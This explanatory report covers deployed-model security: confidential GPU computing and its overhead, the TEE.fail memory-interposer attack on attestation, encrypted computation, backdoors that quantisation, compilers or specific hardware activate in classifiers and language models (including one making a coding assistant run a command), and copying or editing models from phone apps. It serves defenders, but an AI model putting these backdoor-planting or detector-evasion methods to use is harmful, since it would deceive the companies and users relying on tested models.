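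The protection differs between generations of GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H100 encrypts its traffic with the CPU but not its own memory or the direct links between GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts the memory and those links too, according to the same paper. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the encryption to every link in a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to the technology news site VentureBeat.

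Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypts the contents of commands but still leaves much of their metadata readable. An attacker on the host could follow the sequence of commands and perhaps repeat or drop some of them. The time that large transfers take may also reveal their size. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* recommends encrypting the metadata and hiding the timing. Language models produce tokens one at a time in a regular pattern, which might reveal more to another tenant on the machine, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, says that nobody has studied such leaks systematically inside TEEs.

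The L4 that the doorbell company rents has no confidential mode, but the detector is small enough to run on a CPU, so the company could use a TDX virtual machine without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that running language models in a TDX virtual machine on one processor reduced throughput by 5.5% to 10.7%. For small workloads, it was also cheaper than renting a confidential H100.

### What the protection costs

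*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Asad and Grunseid (2026), has the most carefully controlled measurements. The researchers ran each workload twice on one server with eight B200 GPUs, using the same disks and model files and changing only whether the GPUs were in confidential mode and whether the virtual machine used TDX. Both work at Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have an interest in showing that the slowdown is small. They assumed that confidential computing is secure, and did not measure start-up or attestation.

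Inference lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput when the software was well configured. For example, a language model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. With badly configured software, inference lost 30% to 40%. Training on eight GPUs took 10% to 13% longer in the recommended configurations, and 24% longer in one that used 8-bit arithmetic.

Much of the difference comes from how often the CPU sends the GPU instructions. A model runs as many small GPU programs called kernels, and the CPU submits each one over the encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per submission in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, about 12 more. One language model needed about 185 submissions for each round of tokens, so confidential mode added 2.2 milliseconds to a round that normally took 4.5. The arithmetic ran at almost full speed.

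Software can avoid most of these submissions by recording the sequence once and having the GPU replay it. Without recording, a test program with about 181 kernels per round took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode as in normal mode, compared with 1.04 times as long with recording.

Another large loss of throughput came from copying each finished token back to the CPU. Normally the GPU keeps working during the copy, but in confidential mode it had to wait. This reduced the throughput of an eight-billion-parameter model by 34% to 39%. Moving the copying to a separate thread, along with other patches, brought the typical loss on a single GPU down to about 1%.

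The performance loss from encrypting traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid. It is largest when a long prompt leads to a short answer, because reading the prompt requires a lot of communication at once. On eight GPUs, the loss was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 3% for answers of 2,048 tokens. Training moves data between GPUs constantly, and tuning the software can't remove that traffic.

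Other studies, all on older GPUs, found higher costs:

| Study | Hardware | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 to 8 B200s, Intel TDX | About 1–3% less output when well configured, 30–40% less when badly configured |
| Chrapek and colleagues, ETH Zurich | 1 H100, AMD processor | 4–8% less output |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), Mozilla | 1 H100, Intel TDX | 15–17.5% less output, first token 22–28% later |
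| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200, Intel TDX | 35–74% more time between tokens |

These studies used different models, serving software and host processors, so the table doesn't show how much each of those matters. Schambach and colleagues tested a fairly small model in a compressed format on a fast GPU. Each round was probably very short, so a fixed delay took up a large share of it. Their overhead was highest when the server handled one request at a time and lowest when it handled 64 together.

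A tuned system can therefore keep the loss to between 1% and 3%, but a customer who only switches on confidential mode should expect to lose more. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, the Mozilla study, suggests reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity as a starting point. It also found that the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode, which a test under light load would have missed.

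Confidential mode adds a relatively large delay to a small image classifier because the classifier finishes so quickly. If the person detector needed 30 submissions, confidential mode would add 0.36 milliseconds, perhaps more than the calculation itself takes. The server can spread that delay over pictures from 100 doorbells by processing them together, which brings it to 3.6 microseconds per picture.

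### TEE.fail

Memory encryption in a server TEE is meant to protect data from whoever runs the machine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) got around it in *TEE.fail* with an interposer, a small circuit board that carries the signals between a memory module and the processor and lets an attacker record them. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The researchers built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment, using tweezers and a soldering iron.

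The interposer captures only encrypted data, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If the detector writes its answer, "person" or "no person", to one fixed address, an attacker watching that address sees only two different ciphertexts. The attacker can stand in front of the doorbell, note which ciphertext appears, and then read every later answer without the key.

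Chuang and colleagues used the same weakness against the keys that sign attestation reports. Each signature involves a fresh secret number, $k$. The signing program handles $k$ a few bits at a time, and uses each group of bits to choose an entry from a small table. The researchers recorded the ciphertexts as the program filled the table, then matched later ones to the entries to work out $k$. In the common signature scheme ECDSA, a signature consists of two public numbers $r$ and $s$ that satisfy

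$$s = k^{-1}(m + rd) \bmod n,$$

where $m$ is a fingerprint of the message, $d$ is the private key and $n$ is a public constant. Everything except $k$ and $d$ is public, so anyone who learns $k$ can solve for $d$. A single signature was enough.

The attack extracted an Intel-certified key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. The researchers could use this key to sign reports that any computer was running a genuine TDX virtual machine. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own and ran GPU workloads without protection while passing the checks. They extracted signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine on recent AMD processors.

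Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that physical attacks of this type remain outside the scope of the technology's protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says that AMD plans no mitigation. Intel also told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Its earlier TEEs for personal computers did not have this weakness but could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel moved to deterministic encryption to protect up to a terabyte.

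TDX still adds a lot of protection in a guarded data centre. The attacker has to install the interposer inside the server and control its operating system, to route the data they want through the one memory channel that the interposer records. Another tenant can't do that, and neither can an intruder who takes over the hypervisor remotely, but a technician working with a system administrator could, and so could the cloud company. The doorbell company therefore still depends on the provider's locks and staff checks, which confidential computing was supposed to make less important.

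Attestation is more exposed than encryption, because a data center's physical security does not protect keys taken from a server elsewhere. If the key server accepts any report with a valid Intel signature and the right software fingerprint, it might send the model's key to a computer outside any secure building. The company can reduce this risk by accepting only processors that it knows are in a secure building. Some newer designs instead add evidence from a separate security chip to show that the server belongs to an identifiable cloud provider. Chuang and colleagues say that several services began adopting such checks after the disclosure. An edge device has no guarded building around it, so it rarely has the physical security that Intel and AMD assume for servers.

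### Computing on encrypted data

Cryptography can also hide the pictures from the operator without trusting a chip maker. In homomorphic encryption, the server calculates with encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer that only the customer can open. In one simple scheme, multiplying two ciphertexts adds the numbers inside them, so $E(a) \cdot E(b) = E(a+b)$. Raising a ciphertext to a whole-number power $w$ multiplies its contents by $w$. The server can therefore apply the plain-sum detector's weights to encrypted pixels:

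$$\prod_i E(x_i)^{w_i} = E\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i\Big).$$

The phone decrypts the total and checks whether it is above zero. A real network has many layers with other operations in between, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Schemes that can handle these usually approximate them with additions and multiplications. Each operation also adds noise to the ciphertext, and removing the noise takes a lot of computing time.

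Multiparty computation divides the data among several servers instead. A phone could split a brightness of 200 into random shares of 57 and 143 and send one to each of two companies. If the model multiplies the brightness by a weight of 3, the companies calculate 171 and 429, and the phone adds these to get 600, or 3 × 200. Practical systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so that one share reveals nothing. Sums take little computation here too, but the steps between layers require the servers to exchange many messages. The method no longer protects the data if the two companies secretly combine their shares.

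Chrapek and colleagues put the overhead of homomorphic encryption at up to 10,000 times in both computing time and data size, and say that multiparty computation has similar practical problems. If the detector normally takes one millisecond on a server, a 10,000-fold slowdown makes it ten seconds, and the visitor may have left by then. Larger models take longer. In 2023, a three-server system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token from a seven-billion-weight language model. Newer systems are faster, but their overhead is still far greater than that of confidential computing, which is a few per cent to a few tens of per cent.

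Homomorphic encryption also does not by itself prove that the server ran the right model. It makes the most sense for small calculations on very sensitive data, when a delay of seconds or minutes is acceptable.

### Sending only the hard cases to a server

A phone can handle most inputs itself and send the difficult ones to a more powerful model. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles such requests and uses attestation to protect them. Apple keeps a public log with fingerprints of the software its servers may run. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running listed software can open it, and Apple designed those servers to delete the data after answering. Apple also removed the tools that would let its administrators look inside a running server, and it lets outside researchers inspect the software. Customers still have to trust Apple's hardware and how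 it guards its buildings.

The doorbell company could do something similar with its phone app. Suppose the small detector scores each picture from 0 to 1, and the app sends a picture to an attested server only if the score falls between 0.3 and 0.7. If 5% of pictures fall in that range, the other 95% stay on the phone. The server's larger model stays behind query limits, and the company needs far fewer rented GPUs.

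Dividing the work also gives attackers new options. Someone who has copied the small detector can design a picture that it confidently labels "no person", with a score of 0.02, so the app never sends the picture to the better model. An attacker who blocks the doorbell's internet connection can force it to rely on the small detector for everything. The timing of encrypted requests may also show when something unusual is happening at the door. As a check, the app can send the better model a few randomly chosen confident cases, which would catch some misleading pictures but slightly reduce privacy.

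Engineers can also split a model so that the phone runs the first few layers and the server runs the rest. The phone sends the results of its last layer instead of the picture. This keeps the later weights off the phone, but it may not keep the picture private, because researchers have trained networks that reconstruct recognisable pictures from these results. Running more layers on the phone usually makes reconstruction harder, but it also uses more battery and exposes more of the weights to anyone who takes the app apart.

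## Backdoors that appear when a model is compressed for a device

The person detector that runs in a doorbell differs slightly from the one the company tests on its cluster. Engineers first quantise the model and may also prune it, deleting weights that contribute little. A compiler then turns it into instructions for a particular chip, often merging several operations into one, and the chip adds numbers in a different order than the cluster does. Each step changes the model's outputs a little. These changes usually alter the detector's decision only on pictures where it was almost undecided, so companies tend to treat them as a small loss of accuracy. But an attacker can use them to hide a backdoor that is inactive on the cluster and becomes active on the device.

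### How rounding can hide a backdoor

The simplest kind of quantisation picks a step size $s$ and rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of it:

$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s).$$

Eight bits allow 256 different values and four bits only 16, so 4-bit models need much larger steps to cover the same range.

Suppose a tiny model has two weights, 0.26 and 0.24, and raises an alarm when the weighted sum of its inputs is above 0.3. For the inputs 1 and −1, the sum is 0.26 − 0.24 = 0.02, so there is no alarm. Rounding each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.5 changes 0.26 to 0.5 and 0.24 to 0. The sum becomes 0.5, and the alarm goes off. Each weight moved by only 0.24, but they moved in opposite directions, and for these inputs the two changes add up to 0.48.

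An attacker can exploit this rounding. Every weight between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes 0.5, and every weight between −0.25 and 0.25 becomes 0, so many different full-precision models turn into the same quantised model. The attacker first trains a model that misbehaves, in this case with weights of 0.5 and 0. They then retrain it to behave well while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value, which could produce weights of 0.26 and 0.24. The company tests the retrained model, finds nothing wrong, and recreates the malicious model by quantising it.

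Smaller rounding steps make this harder but not impossible. If all weights lie between −1 and 1, 8-bit rounding changes each one by at most 0.004. In a weighted sum of 9,216 inputs that all equal 1, ordinary rounding errors mostly cancel and shift the total by about 0.2. An attacker who gave every error the same sign could shift it by up to 36.

### From image classifiers to language models

*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) traces the idea to Qu-ANTI-zation, a 2021 attack that made image classifiers give the wrong answer only after quantisation. Later attacks worked with a wider range of quantisers, and some researchers built backdoors that appear only after pruning. In 2024 Egashira and colleagues extended the attack to language models. Quantisation alone changed their models' behaviour, without a trigger phrase.

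Yang and colleagues repeated the 2024 attacks on Gemma-2B, a small chat model, and StarCoder-1B, which writes code. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues attacked two translation models, NLLB-200 and M2M100, to make them swap words such as "ally" and "enemy" when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian. The 4-bit results below are for NF4, a format whose 16 values lie closer together near zero.

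| Model | Unwanted behaviour | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Mentions the attacker's keyword | 0.07% | 93% | 89% |
| Gemma-2B | Refuses harmless requests | 2–3% | 26% | 40% |
| StarCoder-1B | Writes insecure code | 20–51% | 97% | 95% |
| NLLB-200 (1.3 billion weights) | Swaps friend and enemy | 0% | 56% | 82% |
| M2M100 (1.2 billion weights) | Swaps friend and enemy | 0% | 83% | 85% |

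The translation attacks left some evidence. NLLB-200's score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, fell from 22.9 at full precision to about 17 after quantisation, which a strict tester might have questioned. Dardini and colleagues used synthetic messages, which may be easier to corrupt than real ones, and ran each experiment only once. In a second experiment, NLLB-200 swapped 84% of the terms at 8 bits instead of 56%, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the jump from zero is too large to be chance.

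### When the attacker has to guess the quantiser

The ranges an attacker has to stay within depend on how the victim will quantise the model. An insider at the company or one of its suppliers may know this, but an outsider who uploads a model to a public website has to guess.

Dardini and colleagues prepared attacks for one 8-bit quantisation method, then quantised the models in other ways to measure how much a wrong guess about the method matters. When quantised with the expected method, NLLB-200 swapped 84% of the terms, compared with 46% under the 4-bit format NF4 and 5% under a 4-bit format whose values are evenly spaced. M2M100 went from 86% with the expected method to between 5% and 6% with NF4. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack will carry over. Changing the quantiser is also an unreliable defence, since preparing NLLB-200 differently raised its NF4 figure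 from 46% to 72%.

An outsider can also prepare for several quantisers at once. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* with adapters, which are small files that adjust a large model for a particular task. In their scenario, a company downloads a trustworthy base model and a stranger's adapter, tests them together at full precision, and then quantises the base model. The attacker does not modify the base model, but trains the adapter to respond to the changes that quantisation makes to that model.

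The researchers built malicious adapters for three tasks: content moderation with Llama-3.1-8B, judging the sentiment of financial news with Mistral-7B, and choosing which software function to call with Qwen3-4B. At full precision, the adapters made the attacker's choice on at most 7.3% of the targeted inputs. That maximum came from the moderation adapter, which was no worse than the honest original. When the models were quantised to 4 bits, using five different methods, the rate rose to between 48% and 100%. The malicious adapters' weights had almost the same overall magnitude as the honest ones, so a scan of the file would have found little.

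The attack still worked, but less reliably, with quantisers that Li and colleagues had not used in training. Its success rate was 25% to nearly 100% with new settings of the methods they had used, 40% to 78% with other 4-bit toolkits, and only 12% to 16% with an 8-bit method. A company that picks an unusual quantiser may weaken such an attack but can't count on stopping it.

### Tools that round in the wrong direction

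The doorbell company trains its own detector, so it may not need to worry about models from third parties, but it probably uses someone else's software to quantise the detector. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* that a compromised quantisation tool can add a backdoor to a clean model just by choosing which weights to round up and which to round down. They call the attack QURA.

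Many quantisation tools ask for a few hundred sample inputs to measure what values typically occur inside the model. QURA's malicious code makes copies of these samples with a small patch in the corner, and chooses rounding directions that push patched pictures towards the attacker's label while leaving other pictures alone. The attacker never sees the training data. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the researchers got these results with a patch covering about 4% of the picture:

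| Network | Bits | Patched pictures that got the attacker's label | Accuracy, ordinary quantisation | Accuracy, QURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 88% | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 35% | 92.1% | 88.9% |
| VGG-16 | 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| VGG-16 | 8 | 61% | 91.1% | 90.5% |
| Vision transformer | 4 | 99.99% | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Vision transformer | 8 | 99% | 97.5% | 97.2% |

The smaller steps of 8-bit quantisation limited QURA on the two older networks but hardly affected it on the vision transformer. In three of the six cases, accuracy was either higher than with ordinary quantisation or at most half a percentage point lower, so the company would have no reason to suspect anything.

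The company still has the original weights, so it can check how far the tool moved each one. Rounding to the nearest value never moves a weight by more than half a step. With a step of 0.5, a weight of 0.4 should become 0.5, so a tool that stores it as 0 has moved it too far. Chen and colleagues suggest looking for such discrepancies. The check isn't conclusive, because some legitimate tools also round weights to the farther value to improve accuracy. A stronger check would be to quantise the model twice, on separate machines with separately obtained copies of the tool, and compare the files byte by byte. That takes little computing for a 325 KB detector, but it works only if the tool gives the same result every time and the two copies don't contain the same malicious code.

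### The same weights on different chips

Even an unchanged file can behave differently on two chips, because they may add the same numbers in a different order and computers round after each addition. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still leaves 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, which brings the total to 1.01 after rounding. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) ran the same calculation on two NVIDIA GPUs. The exact answer is 1, but the A100 gave 0.99999994 and the H100 gave 0.99999905.

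Such differences rarely change a model's answer by accident. Möller and colleagues caused them to do so by adjusting a model until a chosen picture lay almost exactly on the border between two answers. They tested three image classifiers on five NVIDIA GPU set-ups. For almost every pair of set-ups, they could make the model give different answers to the chosen picture more than 94% of the time, while keeping a median of 99.8% of its original performance. The exception was ResNet-18 on a whole A100 and on a partition of an A100, which produced identical numbers.

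This kind of backdoor is narrow, since the attack usually succeeded with up to four chosen pictures in one model and became ineffective with more. It could still help an attacker who wants one particular face or number plate to pass and knows that the company investigates complaints on a different GPU from the one it uses in production.

In *Weight2Shell* (November 2026), researchers at the security company CertiK typed a greeting into Codex, a coding assistant that had permission to run commands on the computer. The Calculator app opened when the language model behind Codex ran on a Mac, but Codex only replied politely when the same model ran on an A100 GPU. The weight files had identical fingerprints, and the model's calculation included no check of which device it was on.

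The researchers used a difference in how the two machines treat extremely small numbers. When they doubled 4,096 values of plus or minus $2^{-130}$, the A100 got every answer right and the software for the Mac's GPU returned zero every time. They then trained the model so that this difference determined whether the model asked to run a command. The command opens Calculator, which is harmless, but an attacker could choose a different one. The demonstration covers one type of Mac and one type of NVIDIA GPU, and an attack on phone chips might have to use a different numerical quirk.

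*FloatDoor* (2026) describes a language-model backdoor that also needs no trigger phrase. Given identical prompts, the model was about three times as likely to write exploitable code on the targeted platform as on others. The paper points out that an attacker could select victims by their hardware, because some devices are concentrated in particular countries, organisations and groups of people.

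Compiling a model can also activate a backdoor. In experiments with six models and three commercial compilers, researchers built backdoors that did nothing before compilation and worked every time afterwards. A phone may compile a model when the user installs the app, in which case the company that released the app never sees the version that runs.

### What compression changes without an attacker

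Quantisation can also change the behaviour of a model that has no backdoor, and the effect is hard to predict. Li and colleagues tested the original, harmless adapters with the same five 4-bit methods. At full precision, the moderation adapter wrongly allowed 7.3% of prohibited requests in one category. After quantisation, it allowed between 6.7% and 10%, depending on the method. The financial adapter's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels, was 95.6 at full precision, 95.8 with one 4-bit method and 78.7 with another.

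Safety training teaches language models to refuse dangerous requests, but the evidence on how well this survives compression is mixed. Li and colleagues cite research that found that 4-bit quantisation largely preserves trustworthiness, but that good scores on ordinary tasks can hide the remaining risks. They also cite evidence that another technique, approximating a model's internal values to save computing time, can weaken safety training.

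Ordinary benchmarks can miss such damage because they rarely contain dangerous requests. Suppose a model complies with 1% of dangerous requests at full precision and 3% after quantisation. It has become three times as dangerous by that measure, but its score on a test of history and mathematics might not move at all. A company that ships a compressed chat model therefore needs to repeat its refusal tests on the compressed version. (Quantisation also affects how easily misleading inputs and flipped memory bits can change a model's answers, but those require an attacker.)

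### Detecting and removing backdoors in quantised models

Backdoor detectors look for signs of tampering without knowing the trigger. One of the best known, Neural Cleanse, calculates the smallest change that would make the model label any picture "cat", then does the same for every other label. If one label needs a much smaller change than the rest, the detector reports a possible backdoor.

Most researchers have tested backdoor detectors on full-precision models. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested five detectors on quantised models. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on German road signs, with a small white square as the trigger. At full precision the detectors found the backdoor in two of ten attempts, both times with Neural Cleanse. At 8 bits they never found it, although the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. At 4 bits Neural Cleanse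 found it only in the road-sign model.

The 8-bit failure may have more to do with the software than with the backdoor. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse needed a change of size 216 for the attacker's label, against a median of 282. On the 8-bit model it reported 27.9 for every label, which suggests that the search had stopped working. Neural Cleanse relies on gradients, and Chen and colleagues note that current tools don't directly support calculating them for quantised models. For the 4-bit test, Pandey and Ye rounded the weights but did the calculations at full precision, and Neural Cleanse could still succeed. A company could do the same with its 8-bit detector by converting the stored whole numbers back into floating-point numbers on the cluster.

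Pandey and Ye recommend running detectors before quantisation. That makes sense for ordinary backdoors, such as those from poisoned training data, but it would miss a backdoor that quantisation activates. It is safer to scan the model both before and after quantisation, though a careful attacker may still evade detection. Neural Cleanse flagged seven of nine QURA image models at first, but none after Chen and colleagues changed how they generated the trigger.

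Instead of looking for the backdoor, a company can try to disrupt it. Yang and colleagues quantise the model once, record how far each weight moved, and shift the original weights slightly in the opposite direction before quantising again:

$$W' = W - \alpha\,(Q(W) - W),$$

where $W$ is the full set of weights, $Q(W)$ is its quantised version and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. In the toy example, rounding moved 0.26 up by 0.24 and 0.24 down by 0.24. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the corrected weights are 0.236 and 0.264, which round to 0 and 0.5. The total for the inputs 1 and −1 is now −0.5, and the alarm stays off. A weight of 0.45 would move only to 0.445 and still round to 0.5, so the correction mainly affects weights that were close to a rounding boundary.

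For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8 bits, Yang and colleagues' defence reduced the success of the Qu-ANTI-zation attack from 98% to 0.14%, while accuracy fell from 90.2% to 88.8%. It also brought Gemma-2B's use of the attacker's keyword back to 0.07%. The results were weaker for MobileNetV2, a compact network of the sort companies put on phones, where the attack still succeeded 11% to 14% of the time at 4 bits. Yang and colleagues chose the setting $\alpha$ partly by measuring the attack's success. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do this, so a real company might get worse results. The method does not cover compromised quantisation tools.

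A little extra training on clean data may work at least as well. Möller and colleagues found that a single training step left at most 6% of their hardware-triggered backdoors working. Li and colleagues retrained their malicious adapters on the quantised base model with up to 256 trusted examples, and the attacks' average success rate fell to between 0% and 6%. Deleting the smallest 30% of the adapters' values left that rate at 68% to 99%. Neither group designed its attack to survive retraining, but an attacker who expects this defence might do so.

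### Testing the exact file on the target hardware

The most direct defence is to test the exact file the company will ship, using the hardware that will run it. According to Dardini and colleagues, testing the final quantised model would have exposed the attack in all their experiments. The targeted behaviour appeared on ordinary inputs, so a tester could have found it without knowing a secret trigger, by including some sentences about allies and enemies.

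Li and colleagues turned this into a formal check. They run the same labelled inputs through the model before and after quantisation, count how many answers change from right to wrong in each category, and reject the model if any category exceeds a set limit. With 60 inputs per category, the check caught their malicious adapters in 99% to 100% of trials. It wrongly rejected benign adapters in at most 4% of trials, and usually in none.

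The limits were generous, however. The moderation test allowed 12.5% of answers in a category to be wrong, so it rejected an adapter only if there were at least eight errors out of 60. If a backdoor affected only one in 20 prohibited requests, the test would typically include three affected requests and the adapter would pass. Stricter limits would catch more attacks, but would also reject more models that had no backdoor and had only been damaged by quantisation.

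The 8-bit detector took 0.66 seconds per picture on the ESP-EYE board, so the company can test the microcontroller doorbell on 10,000 pictures in less than two hours. It can also do much of this testing in a simulator. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, so an 8-bit model that uses only whole numbers should give identical answers everywhere, provided that each chip's software rescales the results in the same way.

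Phones take much more work to test because their hardware and software vary so much. Suppose the app supports 100 phone models and three versions of the operating system, and can run the detector on either the main processor or the accelerator. That makes 600 combinations. If the detector takes 20 milliseconds per picture, testing all of them on 10,000 pictures takes about 33 hours of phone time, and the company also has to obtain 100 phones. For a chat model that writes ten tokens a second, 1,000 answers of 200 tokens take 5.6 hours on each combination, or 139 days of phone time in total. A company would probably test the most popular phones fully and give the rest a shorter test.

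A clean test result can miss rare failures. If a device gives no suspicious answers to 10,000 randomly chosen pictures, the true rate on similar pictures is probably below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a doorbell that classifies one picture a second could still give 26 suspicious answers a day. The test sets no limit on the rate for pictures that an attacker chooses. A QURA model passes unless the test pictures happen to include the right patch, and a hardware-triggered backdoor that responds to four particular pictures will almost certainly pass too.

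The result is also no longer valid when the software changes. A system update can replace the phone's compiler or the accelerator's driver, and the same file may then produce slightly different numbers. The company could include 20 test pictures in the app, with the scores it recorded during testing, and have the app run them after every update. This would take less than half a second on a phone. If the scores differ by more than a small margin, the app can switch from the accelerator to the main processor, or send pictures to the server until the company has tested the new combination.

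## Copying or altering a model through the device's software

Anyone can download the doorbell company's phone app from a public app store, and the person detector comes with it. An attacker who installs the app on their own phone can study it for weeks, change it, and run it in ways the company never intended. They need only software control of the phone to do this.

### Finding the model file

An Android or iPhone app is a compressed package of program code, pictures and other files. Developers usually include the model as a separate file in a standard format, such as the one used by TensorFlow Lite (now LiteRT), Google's software for running models on phones. The format is public, and free tools can list the model's layers and weights, which the file must contain for the phone to run the model.

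*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) measured how many developers protected these files. The researchers collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. To detect encryption, they checked whether the bytes in each model file looked almost perfectly random. In 602 of these apps, or 41%, the models were not encrypted, so copying one took little more than unpacking the app. Models were encrypted in 26% of the apps from Google Play, and in 59% and 66% of those from the Chinese stores. These figures are several years old, and they count a model with scrambled layer names as unprotected.

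### Encrypted files still have to run

Encryption protects a model in storage, but the phone has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. Weights can't be stored only as hashes, as passwords can, because the phone needs their actual values to run the model. The decryption key must also reach the phone, either inside the app or from a server. Someone who controls the phone can therefore let the app decrypt the model and then copy the weights from memory.

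Sun and colleagues tried this with standard tools on 82 apps that seemed to use encryption. Many of the apps never ran a model, often because they first required a local phone number or bank account. Of the 29 that did, the researchers extracted models from 18, or 62%. App developers often license the same model from a specialist supplier, so the models from those 18 apps appeared in 347 apps in total.

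One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them together and encrypted the package again, but the decrypted models still appeared in memory. In 12 of the 15 cases the paper describes individually, the model remained in memory even after an app had finished using it and released the memory. Erasing the model sooner would give an attacker less time to copy it, but the weights have to be in memory during inference.

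### Recovering gradients and changing weights

A competitor can use a copied model as it is. An attacker who wants to build adversarial examples also needs gradients, which show how each pixel affects the error. Mobile formats such as LiteRT normally leave out the functions for calculating these. This makes the attack less convenient, but the attacker can still work out the gradients from the weights in the file. For example, if one layer multiplies its input by 3 and the next multiplies the result by 2, raising the input by 0.1 raises the output by 0.6. The same rule applies to a network with millions of weights.

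Huang and colleagues describe two tools, REOM and TIM, that automate this by rebuilding the model in a form that supports gradients. TIM also recovers the app's code for preparing inputs, so the attacker's pictures get the same resizing and colour adjustments as real ones. If the model is 8-bit, the attacker first has to convert its whole numbers back to floating point, as the company might do when scanning for backdoors.

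Many developers start from a public model and train it further on their own pictures, so an attacker who recognises the public model can prepare adversarial examples on it instead of rebuilding the developer's model. In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) attacked real Android apps this way and succeeded on 38 of 53, according to Huang and colleagues. The iPhone version of an app may be no safer, because other researchers used the Android versions of iPhone apps to prepare attacks on the iPhone models.

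But having the file doesn't guarantee a successful attack. *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps* (2022) examined 245 models from 62,583 apps. Existing attack algorithms worked directly on only 16 of them, or 6.5%. The researchers raised this to 116, or 47%, with a method that included building suitable datasets and training substitute models.

An attacker can also change the weights. Mobile software treats a model as read-only, but an attacker can still edit a copy of the file. Huang and colleagues describe TYPHON, an attack that rebuilds the model in a writable form, calculates new values for selected weights without training, and writes them back. The altered model can have a backdoor or make more mistakes on chosen inputs, while working normally on others.

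The difficult part is choosing which weights to change. In the simplified detector, which adds up weighted pixels, an attacker could raise the threshold so far that the detector never reports anyone, but the owner would notice when the first visitor went unreported. To make a real detector miss only people with a yellow sticker, the attacker has to find weights that affect its response to the sticker and little else. Huang and colleagues list finding such weights as an open problem for attackers.

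Rewriting models in real apps is often feasible, though. A tool that changes weights in a similar way to add a watermark, a hidden mark of ownership, worked on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play. It failed on apps that resisted repackaging or used unfamiliar decryption functions.

An attacker can leave the model file unchanged and instead alter the code that prepares the model's inputs, for example by rotating every picture before the detector receives it. The model would make more mistakes, but its file would still match the company's fingerprint. An integrity check therefore has to cover the surrounding code as well as the weights.

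### Making the file harder to read

Obfuscation tries to make a model hard to understand without changing its answers. Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, built a tool that combines five methods:

- It replaces the names of layers with random strings.
- It moves the weights out of the model file and into the program code.
- It gives false information about the shapes of the data.
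- It adds false connections between layers.
- It adds layers that have no effect on the answer.

The researchers tested the tool on ten models. None of the five extraction methods they tried could recover a protected model, and protecting the models did not change their answers. Inference took about 1% longer and used about 20% more memory on average, though one small model needed 60% more. The app also grew by 3.2 to 59.8 MB, mostly because the tool creates separate code for each renamed layer. That is acceptable on most phones, but even the smallest increase is larger than the reference microcontroller's 2 MB of storage.

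The following year, largely the same group defeated this protection. In *DynaMO*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) observed the disguised models while they were running. A layer must load its real weights before using them, whatever its name, so the researchers recorded the weights at that point. They also made each layer pass its input through unchanged, and identified it as a decoy if the model's output stayed the same. The attack recovered 98.76% of the weights and took 5 to 20 minutes per model.

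Their replacement, also called DynaMO, keeps some of the original weights from appearing even in memory. Take two layers that multiply by 3 and then by 2. If the tool changes these to 1.5 and 4, the product is still 6, but neither original number ever appears. The trick also works when the model replaces negative numbers with zero between the layers (an operation called ReLU). For any positive number $a$,

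$$\left(\tfrac{1}{a}W_2\right)\mathrm{ReLU}(aW_1x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x),$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the two layers' weights and $x$ is the input. DynaMO chooses the pairs of layers and the values of $a$ at random. It also gives some of the decoy layers part of the correction to do, so removing them changes the answer.

The group's own attack then recovered only 52.52% of the weights correctly. On a Xiaomi phone, inference took about 1% longer than with the unprotected models. Average memory use rose 28.1%, from 58.4 to 74.8 MB, but the older tool alone used 72.8 MB in the same test, so the new step added only 2 MB.

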